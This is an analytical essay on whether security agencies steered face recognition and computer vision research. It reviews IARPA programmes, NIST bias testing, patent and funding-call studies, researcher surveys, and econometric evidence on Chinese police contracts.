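In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. The subjects had not posed for a recognition test, so lighting, expression and background varied. Many similar datasets followed. Raji and Fried attribute this change to researchers' demand for more natural images, not to a government requirement.

IARPA adopted the idea some years later. In June 2013 Mark Burge, who managed its new Janus programme, told prospective contractors that "the time of mugshot-to-mugshot matching is past". His slides (Burge 2013, in *Janus Proposers' Day*) used the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier as an example. Investigators had thousands of images from phones and security cameras, but few showed a face from the front. Existing software picked the best frame of a video and compared it with a mugshot. Burge wanted software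 that would combine every available view of a person into one model and still work with a partial face or incorrect information.

IARPA also paid for a new public test set. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (Klare, Klein et al., 2015) describes it and points out a weakness in Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose makers had found faces with an automatic detector that worked well only on people looking roughly towards the camera. That set therefore left out profiles and half-hidden faces, and the best programs already recognised about 99 per cent of the rest at a false match rate of 1 per cent. For the new set, Klare and colleagues paid online workers to mark faces by hand, including those that detectors missed. The new set contained 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 people from around the world.

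IARPA therefore followed academic researchers in using web images, but made the problem harder in a way that suited intelligence work. The dates do not show who paid for Labeled Faces in the Wild, so they cannot rule out earlier agency influence on it.

Raji and Fried draw a stronger conclusion from their history, arguing that police and military surveillance shaped the tasks, the data and even the measures of success, and that researchers should recognise face recognition as "a military and carceral technology". Their chronology supports this best for the early tasks, because other uses, such as unlocking phones, appeared in the datasets only after 2014. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the agencies, because a survey of datasets has no comparison group. The survey also leaves out video and whole-body datasets, so it misses some of the work that agencies influenced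 most.

The move to the web made datasets much larger and consent much rarer. Between 1996 and 2007 the average dataset had about 11,000 images, and after 2014 it had 2.6 million. Researchers who held photo sessions could ask people's permission, but asking was impractical for millions of downloaded pictures. Government agencies had not always asked permission either. The visa applicants of 2002 had submitted their photographs to travel, and some official datasets used mugshots of people who had since died.

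### What IARPA wanted from video

Aladdin Video, one of IARPA's early programmes, aimed to search large collections of video clips for events. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, told Route Fifty that Aladdin could distinguish a birthday party from break dancing, or from somebody explaining how to build a bomb. Recognising objects is not enough for this, since a kitchen table and a pair of hands could appear in a cake recipe or a bomb-making lesson. IARPA asked researchers to combine information from pictures and sound with ways of representing knowledge about events.

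Deep Intermodal Video Analytics (DIVA) dealt with continuous footage from several cameras. A clip on a video-sharing site usually has a subject, but a security camera may record an empty car park for hours, so the software had to detect whether any activity was taking place.

IARPA also paid for data it could share. Researchers without clearances can't train models on classified images, so the agency looked for unclassified ones or assembled a set that resembled the classified material. AFCEA's *Seeing Is Believing For Artificial Intelligence* reports Matheny's admission that this was very expensive. Such data lets outside researchers work on an agency's problem without seeing its files.

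Aladdin is fairly weak evidence that procurement steered research, because companies that hosted videos also wanted to search them. BRIAR, a later programme, is much stronger evidence. It requires researchers to identify people from at least 300 metres away, through turbulent air and from steep angles, as Biometric Update's *IARPA launches tender opportunity for whole body biometric identification from a distance* reports. Lars Ericson, its manager, told AFCEA that long distances and high viewpoints were uncommon in academic research and in uses outside government. BRIAR also uses gait to identify people, as DARPA's research did two decades ago.

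### ImageNet and the neural networks

ImageNet is the strongest evidence against the idea that security agencies directed computer vision research. It is a collection of millions of labelled web photographs, mostly of ordinary things such as dogs and furniture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won its annual contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a deep neural network. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to deep learning.

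The team that introduced ImageNet in 2009 acknowledged support from the National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo, as well as university fellowships. Canadian public research funds had supported Hinton's work on neural networks for years. None of these funders is a security agency, and DARPA's deep learning programme did not produce the breakthrough either.

Face recognition changed for the same reasons. In 2014 Facebook researchers presented DeepFace, a neural network trained on four million photographs from the company's users. It scored 97.35 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 27 per cent fewer errors than the previous best. No government dataset at the time had as many labelled pictures of each person in everyday settings.

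IARPA does not seem to have foreseen the shift to neural networks. In slides from 2013, the year after AlexNet's victory, Burge suggested three-dimensional head models and two older statistical methods without mentioning neural networks, but told applicants not to feel limited by these examples. When IARPA and NIST ran a prize contest in 2017, Chris Boehnen, the manager, attributed rapid progress largely to "the availability of unconstrained training data", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Face Recognition Prize Challenge*. Matheny gave a similar explanation, and told AFCEA that IARPA's practice was to fund groups already at the leading edge of their fields.

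Security agencies thus followed others in adopting the most important method. The ImageNet contest used the common task method, which DARPA had promoted in speech research, but this influenced the contest's form rather than its subject. The agencies could still choose which problems to fund. A company with millions of holiday photographs had little reason to work on recognising a face seen from a mast 300 metres away, and IARPA paid researchers to apply the new networks to such cases.

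### What the tests gave the public

According to *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), NIST's face tests are free and open to developers worldwide, and NIST publishes the results. The test photographs stay hidden from developers, as in the speech evaluations.

The tests have also shown that the systems work better on some groups of people than on others. In 2002 the leading systems' identification rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher for men than for women. They identified 62 per cent of people aged 18 to 22 and 74 per cent of those aged 38 to 42. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to a related problem by finding that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex did up to 30 per cent worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

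The following year, NIST published a much larger study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), using government photographs, including mugshots with a recorded race. For the other photographs, NIST had only the country of birth, so the analysts compared 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, later said that with good photographs, false non-match rates differed little between groups, but differences in false match rates were "massive". Women had more false matches than men, and people from East Asia and Africa had more than people from elsewhere. Some Chinese programs instead made more false matches among Europeans, which suggests that the faces in the training data were partly responsible.

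A false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Agencies paid for face recognition tests to help them find people, but the same photographs and scoring methods also produced some of the best public evidence of this danger. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists error rates by age, sex and race for individual programs, in a table last updated in March 2025.

Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reports that NIST closed its face tests in the summer of 2025 to install new computers and datasets, and planned to reopen them on 8 September. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers the March 2026 results for comparing pairs of photographs, in which a new program from ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs. In August 2026 the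 French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's database-search test. According to asmag, it ranked first on mugshots, including a search among 12 million people, and made over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

In his slides, Grother illustrates the progress since neural networks arrived with a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 could not match the photographs, but programs from 2024 and 2025 match them easily, at thresholds that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would pass.

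Police results can look very different from NIST's test results. NIST found in 2018 that the best programs failed in 0.2 per cent of searches, while 96 per cent of the alerts in eight London trials from 2016 to 2018 pointed to the wrong person. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of searches and the second is a share of alerts. As with data mining for terrorists, most alerts will be false if very few people in the crowd are wanted.

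A laboratory test also cannot measure what officers do with a match. At least nine wrongful arrests after face recognition errors had been documented in the United States by March 2026, according to FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

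## Papers, patents, funding calls and interviews

An agency's test programme covers only the problems the agency chose, so it can't show whether whole fields turned towards surveillance or defence. To find out, researchers have analysed thousands of papers, patents and funding calls, and interviewed scientists about their careers.

### From conference papers to patents

The largest of these studies covers computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in Nature in 2025) linked more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The papers came from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential meeting, between 1990 and 2020. The links came from an existing database, and a manual check found that over 99 per cent of them were correct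 but that the database missed about 22 per cent of the real links.

Six people then read 100 papers from 2010 to 2020 and, for each paper, one patent that cited it. They went through the text and figures line by line and recorded the most specific kind of human data each document dealt with.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
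| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Non-human data only | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people.

These figures depend on a very broad definition. Kalluri and colleagues count as surveillance any case of "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". A car that brakes for a pedestrian and a phone that recognises its owner both fit this definition. They counted one paper on dividing a scene into objects as targeting a human space because its example was a photograph of an office. Readers who think rooms and roads should not count can use the first two rows alone, which give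 71 per cent of papers and 65 per cent of patents.

Kalluri and colleagues give two arguments for the broad definition. First, scholars of surveillance have long held that even the possibility of being watched makes people fearful and leads them to censor themselves. Second, computer vision researchers often use the word "objects" to include people. One paper in the sample never mentions humans in its text, but the labels in its first figure, printed in 3-point type, include "person sitting". This is a good reason not to trust a paper's neutral vocabulary. However, a definition that covers pedestrians and office furniture cannot distinguish what an intelligence agency wants from what a carmaker wants.

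The sample also contains only papers cited by at least one patent, so the 90 per cent figure does not describe computer vision as a whole. Some news coverage applied it to the whole field anyway. The subtitle of Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, "Most computer-vision research is for spying on people", also presents a possible use as the research's purpose.

### The fivefold rise

Because 23,000 patents were too many to read by hand, Kalluri and colleagues read a sample and used a list of words to classify the rest. While reading the sample, they noted words that indicated human bodies, body parts, spaces or other human data. For each word, they checked ten random patents that contained it to see whether it referred to people. They dropped "store", for example, because it usually meant computer memory. A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from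 the final list, and a paper counted if at least one such patent cited it.

Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that any patent cited, 50 per cent had a surveillance patent. In the 2010s it was 79 per cent of 2,327. (Each decade covers eight years, because the conference did not meet in 1990 or 1995, and papers from 2018 and 2019 were too recent for most of their patents to have appeared.) The number of papers with surveillance patents therefore rose from about 332 to about 1,838, or more than fivefold. The increase has two parts:

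(2,327 / 664) × (79 / 50) ≈ 3.5 × 1.6 ≈ 5.5

The larger factor, 3.5, is growth in the number of papers that patents cited for any purpose. A bigger conference or more patenting could have caused that growth without any turn towards surveillance. Any change in the field's direction would appear in the rise from 50 to 79 per cent.

That rise is hard to interpret because a paper counts if even one patent citing it contains a listed word, so papers with more citing patents are more likely to count. If, for illustration, each patent had a 40 per cent chance of containing a listed word, a paper with one citing patent would have a 40 per cent chance of counting, and a paper with three would have a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³). The share would therefore rise if more patents cited each paper from the 2010s, even if the patents themselves had not changed. However, papers from the 1990s had longer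 to be cited, which raises their chance of counting. The list may also suit recent vocabulary better, since the team compiled it from papers published after 2009 and the patents that cite them.

However, the word list seems to have missed many patents that involve human data. It flagged a little over 11,000 patents, about half of the total, whereas the readers found human data in 86 per cent of their sample.

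A separate comparison of paper titles supports the idea that the field changed. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "semantic", "action" and "person" of the 2010s. Links to surveillance patents were also widespread. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74 per cent had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 per cent of countries and 69 per cent of subfields. The United States and China produced by far the most papers cited in surveillance patents.

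According to Nature Asia, Jathan Sadowski wrote in a commentary published with the study in Nature that it revealed close ties between academic research and surveillance by the military, the police and companies. The study does show that people who patent surveillance methods draw on academic papers. But a patent citation shows only that someone later saw a use for a method, and they may never have built it. It is not evidence of who paid for the original research or why the researchers did it.

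Kalluri and colleagues suggest that the ranking of institutions by surveillance patents is consistent with the history of military support for American universities. But many of these institutions lead the rest of computer science too, so they would probably top the list anyway. Large technology companies also rank near the top, and they had their own reasons to recognise people in photographs. Detecting an agency's influence would require sorting the papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements and comparing similar papers with and without security funding.

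### What the Defense Department asked for

Funding calls bear more directly on whether agencies steer research, because agencies write them before the research takes place. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website. They narrowed these to the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the documents, group them by topic and find programmes that recur from year to year. But they based their argument on a close reading of only three recurring programmes of university research and some of the 101 documents found by searching for DARPA calls that mention AI.

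Widder and colleagues call the relationship between the department and academic researchers "mutual enlistment". The department describes a military need and invites proposals. Researchers who want the grant describe their work in terms of that need, and so begin to see the problem as the department does. The grants also pay for students, some of whom the department hopes to employ. The officials who write the calls, in turn, learn from researchers which techniques are fashionable and redefine the department's needs to match.

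The funding calls clearly show the first half of this process. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which pays professors for ambitious "blue sky" work, required in 2024 that the research be "related to long-term national security needs". It also aimed to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army programme for historically Black colleges and universities invited research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and suggested it might help aim artillery.

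One of DARPA's calls was directly about surveillance. In 2010 its Mind's Eye programme set out to build a camera that would understand what it saw and send a text message about anything of interest, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. If someone carried a box into a building and came out without it, the software was meant to infer that the box was still inside. DARPA wanted researchers to move from recognising objects to recognising actions, and "action" is one of the words that became more common in the titles Kalluri and colleagues compared. The timing is equally consistent with steering by DARPA and with the growth of online video, which gave companies the same interest and researchers a great deal of footage.

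DARPA returned to the problem in 2022 with ECOLE, a programme for analysing images and video. This time it wanted software that would learn from a human analyst working alongside it. Widder and colleagues read this as a possible admission that the 2010 plan had been too ambitious. If so, the agency had sustained research on the topic for twelve years without getting what it wanted.

### Influence in the other direction

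The best evidence in the funding calls that researchers also influence the department is the change in how officials wrote about deep learning. In 2017 and 2018, when most computer vision researchers had already adopted deep neural networks, officials were still writing about the networks' "crippling fragility" and doubting that they could control military systems. Several calls prohibited applicants from using deep learning. From about 2020, officials began to describe AI as inevitable, though they still listed its faults.

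The prohibitions were an open attempt to steer research. The department offered money for alternatives to deep learning, the dominant method. The money may have kept some alternatives going, but the field as a whole carried on with deep learning, and within a few years the department had accepted the researchers' view.

Other fashions followed a similar course. In the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, one of the three recurring programmes, control theory was prominent in the late 2000s and gave way to big data and network science around 2012. In the Vannevar Bush fellowships, the 2016 neuroscience topic included helping soldiers cope with lack of sleep and recover from brain injuries, while later versions mostly treated the brain as a source of ideas for AI. AI vocabulary even appeared in the department's social science programme. Its 2013 call first referred to "belief formation",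 which a revision changed to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm.

The officials routinely turned such fashions into military research by using what Widder and colleagues call the "one small problem" caveat. They would praise a method in a funding call, then name the obstacle to using it in war. In a 2021 call, for instance, they praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, then asked whether it would work on practical problems. The department thus set the conditions under which the researchers' method had to work. DARPA and IARPA did much the same with long-range face recognition.

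Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as "indicative" rather than comprehensive. They do not count how many calls for basic research mention a battlefield, so their examples may be typical or may be the most striking ones in 7,187 documents. They also say that studying the contracts the department awarded would add to their findings. Calls show what officials hoped to buy, but a professor could mention artillery in a proposal, win the grant and then do the research they had already planned.

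The collection is also limited as evidence about domestic surveillance because it covers only the Defense Department, leaving out IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security.

### The dispute over basic research

Many scientists who would not work on a weapon will accept military money for basic research, which the Defense Department defines as study that aims at greater knowledge "without specific applications" in mind. The department budgets separately for applied research, which starts from a particular need. In 2022 the two together made up less than 10 per cent of its spending on research and development. Basic research got about a third as much as applied, which puts it below 2.5 per cent of the total.

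The case for accepting the department's money is that anyone can use the results of basic research. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department, and its policy lets researchers publish their findings by default, with exceptions. A published result about how machines learn is as useful to a hospital as to an army, and the department cannot withdraw it.

Widder and colleagues reply that the label gives researchers moral cover without separating their work from war. In the same document, the department can promise researchers freedom from any application and then favour proposals that suit its plans. Some calls, such as one from the Navy on AI, cover both basic and applied research and hardly distinguish them. Universities can also define categories of research to suit themselves. Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists distinguished weapons research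 from other military research, and classed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as the latter because the university had not itself mounted any weapons on it.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) build on this argument and on the patent study. They argue that even basic research for a military agency brings universities and armed forces closer together, makes the relationship seem normal and helps people and knowledge move between them. They advise AI researchers to refuse military money where they can and seek funding from civilian agencies, foundations or crowdfunding instead. They recognise that a doctoral student has less freedom to refuse than a tenured professor.

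Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's article is a sympathetic response to the two studies and does not test them. It repeats the figure that the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose 16-fold between 2022 and 2023, from $269 million to $4.3 billion. That figure needs care, because Widder and colleagues report that defence spending on AI nearly tripled in the same period. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes money that contracts might eventually pay out, in which case the smaller one is the better guide to what researchers received.

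Critics and defenders of basic research mostly argue about responsibility rather than steering. A mathematician can contribute to a weapon with a theorem that would have appeared anyway, and an agency can steer research towards something its critics would welcome, as DARPA did when it paid for work on privacy under Total Information Awareness. How much a grant steers research depends on how much choice it leaves the researcher. The Vannevar Bush fellowship lets professors propose their own projects within broad fields, so it probably changes their topics less than Mind's Eye did. It may have more effect on where their students go to work.

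### What language researchers remember

Sireesh Gururaja and David Gray Widder, two of the three people who studied the funding calls, had already helped interview researchers about the history of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, they and three colleagues spoke to 26 people for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They chose some for variety and found others through recommendations. Of the 26, 69 per cent worked in universities and the rest in industry, 19 per cent were women, and only one worked outside the United States.

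The older participants recalled a small field in which everybody knew everybody. DARPA's "patient money" came without required deliverables or even a statement of work, and researchers impressed one another with demonstrations. One participant blamed Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, for ending this approach. The participant said the agency had paid for "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough until Tether arrived, after which its attitude was "show me the metrics".

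The date is doubtful. Other participants credited Charles Wayne and Allen Sears, whose speech recognition contests at DARPA began in 1987, so Tether cannot have started the practice 14 years later. A published tribute to Wayne, which the interviewers cite, also puts the change in DARPA's priorities in the mid-1980s. DARPA had not always been a patient funder before then, since its first speech programme had ended amid a dispute over testing.

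The recollection may still be accurate in a narrower sense. Under Tether, DARPA set numerical targets for programmes such as EARS, and it may have extended annual measurement to researchers who had not faced it before. Participants generally remembered benchmarks becoming important in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which would make sense if the practice spread slowly from DARPA's speech contractors to everyone else. Since one anonymous memory from about 20 years later can't settle the matter, it would have to be checked against stronger evidence, such as DARPA's grant agreements from before and after 2001.

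The interviews have other weaknesses. The interviewers spoke only to people with at least three publications in the field, most of whom had stayed and done well. This excluded anyone who gave up when DARPA stopped paying for unmeasured work, or who left because long-term funders favoured others. ChatGPT came out in the month the interviews began, and participants often mentioned it. That upheaval may have led them to remember the past as calmer than it was. The interviewers also added questions about funding as the project went on, so not everyone was asked the same things.

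The interviewers checked what they heard by counting authors and citations in the field's main archive of papers. The number of people publishing each year grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, which fits the interviewees' memory of a small community becoming a large one. The counts don't cover the terms of DARPA's grants. Yet a year later, Widder and colleagues cited the interviews as evidence that the Defense Department's switch from patient funding to benchmarks had "meaningfully affected" the field. The two studies share two authors, so the second can't independently confirm the first.

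Participants also attributed the shift to benchmarks to causes other than DARPA. They said the field had become too big for researchers to judge work by reputation, and newcomers from statistics and machine learning had brought their habits of measurement with them. Some celebrated the change because comparing results helped people exchange ideas. Others complained that methods that did not score well at once could no longer get funding, and cited neural networks, which remained out of favour until 2011. If they are right, DARPA's metrics delayed the most important method in modern AI. But neural networks also lacked the data and processors they needed, so it is hard to say how much sooner they would have succeeded with more patient funders.

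When discussing recent years, participants said much more about software than about DARPA. Free toolkits such as Facebook's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow let a student get good results within an hour. Participants suggested that such tools work as a hidden form of funding, because they make some projects cheap and leave others relatively expensive. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the archive cited BERT, a Google language model. Companies now influence research through the tools they give away, much as DARPA once drew researchers to its problems by giving them data and a contest.

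### Whether researchers would take the money

Grants can redirect only researchers who are willing to apply for them, and the most recent large survey suggests that many have reservations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from a survey sent in summer 2024 to almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers. When asked how governments should change their AI funding, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much say in research priorities.

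The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Only a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States. The question was also about public budgets, and someone who wants the government to spend less on military AI might still apply for a military grant.

In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked AI specialists at American companies how they would feel about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. The survey took place in the spring of 2020, two years after thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse images. About 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. The most persuasive reasons in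 favour were interesting research and the chance to do good. The most common reasons against were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm.

Only 160 people answered, 4 per cent of those invited. Aiken and colleagues checked that the respondents were similar to other AI specialists in where they worked and what they did, but could not check whether they had similar opinions. People who had worked on defence projects were more favourable than those who had not. Experience may have reassured them, or reluctant people may have avoided such jobs.

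Researchers' views on military work depend heavily on the application. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an earlier survey, from September and October 2019, of 524 researchers who had recently had papers accepted at one of two leading machine learning conferences. They had little trust in national militaries and were strongly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected less to other military work. Aiken and colleagues similarly found more willingness to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones.

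Respondents to the 2020 survey were also more positive about defence grants for basic research than for applied research. This supports one step in the argument about moral shelter, that the label "basic research" reassures people. If it does, the department can use it to attract researchers who would otherwise stay away. But only 42 people answered that question, and they worked for companies, whereas the fellowships and university programmes that Widder and colleagues studied are aimed at academics.

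## Statistical studies of what government contracts do to innovation

Economists have estimated how winning a government contract affects a company. The most detailed estimates come from China's face recognition industry, where local police are major customers and official records cover both police purchases and the companies' software releases.

### Separating the contract from the winner

Companies that win government contracts usually have advantages beforehand. Chinese face recognition firms with government contracts had released about 23 software products, on average, before they won their first contract. Firms that never won one released about 15 over the whole period that the records cover. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore overstate the effect of the contracts.

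Economists remove part of this problem by comparing the winners' growth with that of similar firms over the same months, which cancels out permanent advantages and industry-wide trends. The comparison is still wrong if the winners were about to grow faster anyway, perhaps because the police picked firms that were already developing promising products. Some studies therefore use something that affects who gets the money but is unrelated to a firm's prospects, such as the cutoff score in a grant competition.

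A government contract can hinder or help a firm's other work. Engineers building a police system can't work on other projects at the same time, and the firm may spend public money in place of its own. Economists call these effects crowding out. Crowding in happens when a contract brings money, knowledge or data that makes the firm's other work easier.

### Police video as an input

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, set out how both effects can occur at once. They describe a firm that makes commercial and government software with two production functions, which are formulas for how much a firm can make from its inputs:

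Commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

Government software = G(government data, private data, shared tools, government staff)

The full versions also account for the firm's own strengths and anything else the contract brings, such as political connections. Data and tools appear in both formulas because a firm can use them twice. Video from street cameras can train a program that tracks suspects for the police, and the same video or trained program can help the firm sell a system that tracks shoppers in a store. Staff can't be shared this way because an engineer can do only one job at a time.

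Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra police video lets a firm make three more commercial products, and that the tools it builds to handle so much video lead to one more. If the police work also takes away engineers who would have made two products, the net gain is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. If those engineers would have made five, the firm has a net loss of one. The gain also shrinks if the firm already has private data that is just as good.

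China had little private data of that quality at the time. The founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that "government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us". A contract from August 2018 required a firm to supply a police department in Heilongjiang Province with a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

### Many cameras or few

To measure the net effect, Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them against nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had at least one contract. The main comparison covers firms whose first contract came from a public security agency, a category that includes police departments, border control and some "smart city" offices.

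They then classed each of these contracts as data-rich if, when it was signed, the prefecture (the level of government below the province) had bought more than the median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras relative to population, and as data-scarce otherwise. For the outcome, they counted the software that each firm had registered with the industry ministry, as Chinese firms must do for new products and major upgrades. A neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled examples sorted the products into commercial, government and general-purpose software.

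The table shows the logic of the comparison with invented numbers of commercial products per firm.

| Firms | Before | Three years later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First police contract, many cameras | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| First police contract, few cameras | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| No police contract yet | 8 | 11 | 3 |

A direct comparison of the top and bottom rows after three years would suggest that a contract is worth 19 − 11 = 8 products. Three of the nine products that firms in the top row added would have come anyway, if they would otherwise have grown like the firms in the bottom row. Some of the rest come from benefits that any police contract brings, such as money and reputation. The middle row makes it possible to subtract those as well:

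(9 − 3) − (7 − 3) = 2

The two products are the effect of working for a police force with more cameras. This estimate comes from a triple-differences design, which compares outcomes over time, between firms with and without a contract, and between contracts with more and less data.

Firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.0 more commercial products after one year than firms with data-scarce contracts, and 1.9 more after three years, an increase of about 20 per cent on what they had released before the contract. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the three-year estimate is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.9, and the 18-month estimate can't be distinguished from zero. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products over the three years, so crowding in was stronger than crowding out, since their commercial output rose alongside their government work.

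Police data explains only part of the growth. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial software products in the three years after winning, by the same regression. If the contract caused all of that increase, data accounts for roughly a quarter of the effect of a data-rich contract (1.9 of 7.7 products). The 5.8 is less reliable, however, because the comparison between contracts with many and few cameras was designed to isolate only the 1.9.

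### Rival explanations

Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had released more software before the contract, so they may have been better firms already. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that these firms were pulling ahead before the contract, and the estimate hardly changed when they allowed growth rates to vary with firms' age, size and past output.

Prefectures with many cameras might also offer other advantages. The researchers tested the most likely ones:

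- Money and local customers: they controlled for the value of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture and the tasks in the contract's text.
- Reputation: they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary, and so had less to prove.
- Connections: they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and then all contracts from a firm's home province.

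The effect survived each test. It also survived when they counted only major releases, or only software for video, which needs the most data.

Conflicting figures in the paper weaken one of their supporting arguments. They repeated the analysis, this time comparing police contracts with contracts from bodies such as schools and banks, and got a similar result. They argued that better firms could not explain both results, because the police as a whole hired better-funded firms while police with many cameras, whose contracts were data-rich, hired worse-funded ones. A footnote supports this with average capital of $13 million for firms with data-rich contracts and $61 million for those with data-scarce ones. But the paper's main table gives $35.3 million and $19.9 million, the opposite order. If the table is right, better-funded firms got both the police contracts and the data-rich ones, so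 this argument does not rule out better firms as the explanation. The other tests do not depend on it.

A more basic limit is that nobody observed firms receiving the data. Beraja and colleagues measured the number of cameras near the police department that signed the contract, and inferred that the firm could learn from the video. They acknowledge that law or technology may stop a firm from reusing the video, in which case it would have to reuse the program trained on it. Their best evidence that firms received data is that those with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and transmitting data, which they would need to handle a sudden increase in video. More firms also competed for data-rich contracts, and they submitted lower bids, as one would expect if they valued the video.

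The neural network that sorted the software was also imperfect, agreeing with human labels on a product's intended customer only 72 per cent of the time. Random errors would blur the difference between commercial and government products. They are unlikely to have created the effect, which stayed the same when the researchers kept only the products that the network classified with more confidence.

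### Unrest, purchases and more software

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether political unrest leads local governments to buy face recognition for the police, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the firms that supply it innovate more. They used a global database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.

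Unrest led police to buy more surveillance technology. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.7 contracts (0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter. Camera purchases rose by more than twice as much, measured in standard deviations. The increase came mostly in the quarter after the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

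But a local boom might cause both unrest and spending on technology. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but presumably not whether the police want software. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. With this method, the effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. These estimates depend partly on chance, because the procedure splits the data at random. When the researchers repeated the main version with 100 random splits, the median was 0.24, so the first estimate of about 0.2 is safer to use.

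They then tested whether the technology worked by measuring how strongly places reacted to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less face recognition would have been misleading, since unrest was a reason to buy it. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of face recognition contracts cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, nor did face recognition bought by other public bodies. The estimate of a quarter is statistically fragile, however, since in two of the four versions it meets only the looser 10 per cent standard of significance.

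Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were commercial. These firms were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract, in a similar place, came from another public body. Exports were rare in this industry, so the difference amounts to a tripling of the likelihood.

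The gap in software between these two groups of winners depends on what the researchers held constant. It was 9.8 products in the simplest version, but fell to 4.0, with a margin of error that included zero, once they controlled for firm size and contract value. When they used the weather to predict unrest and kept the same controls, the gap was 4.1 and statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues consider these controls too strict because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is fair if the aim is to measure everything a police contract does, but it also means that a good part of the larger figure may come from police contracts being bigger, rather than from data or political control.

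The political motive made little difference to the type of software. Police contracts signed after unrest led to at least as much commercial software as those signed in calmer times.

The researchers also looked for harm to firms without contracts, which might have lost staff or customers to the winners, and found none. In places that had experienced unrest, local firms without contracts released about 24 more products over the following two years, more than twice the gain estimated for the winners. It seems implausible that these firms gained more from other firms' contracts than the winners did. Unrest may have been more common in cities where the software industry was growing anyway, so this result is poor evidence of a spillover.

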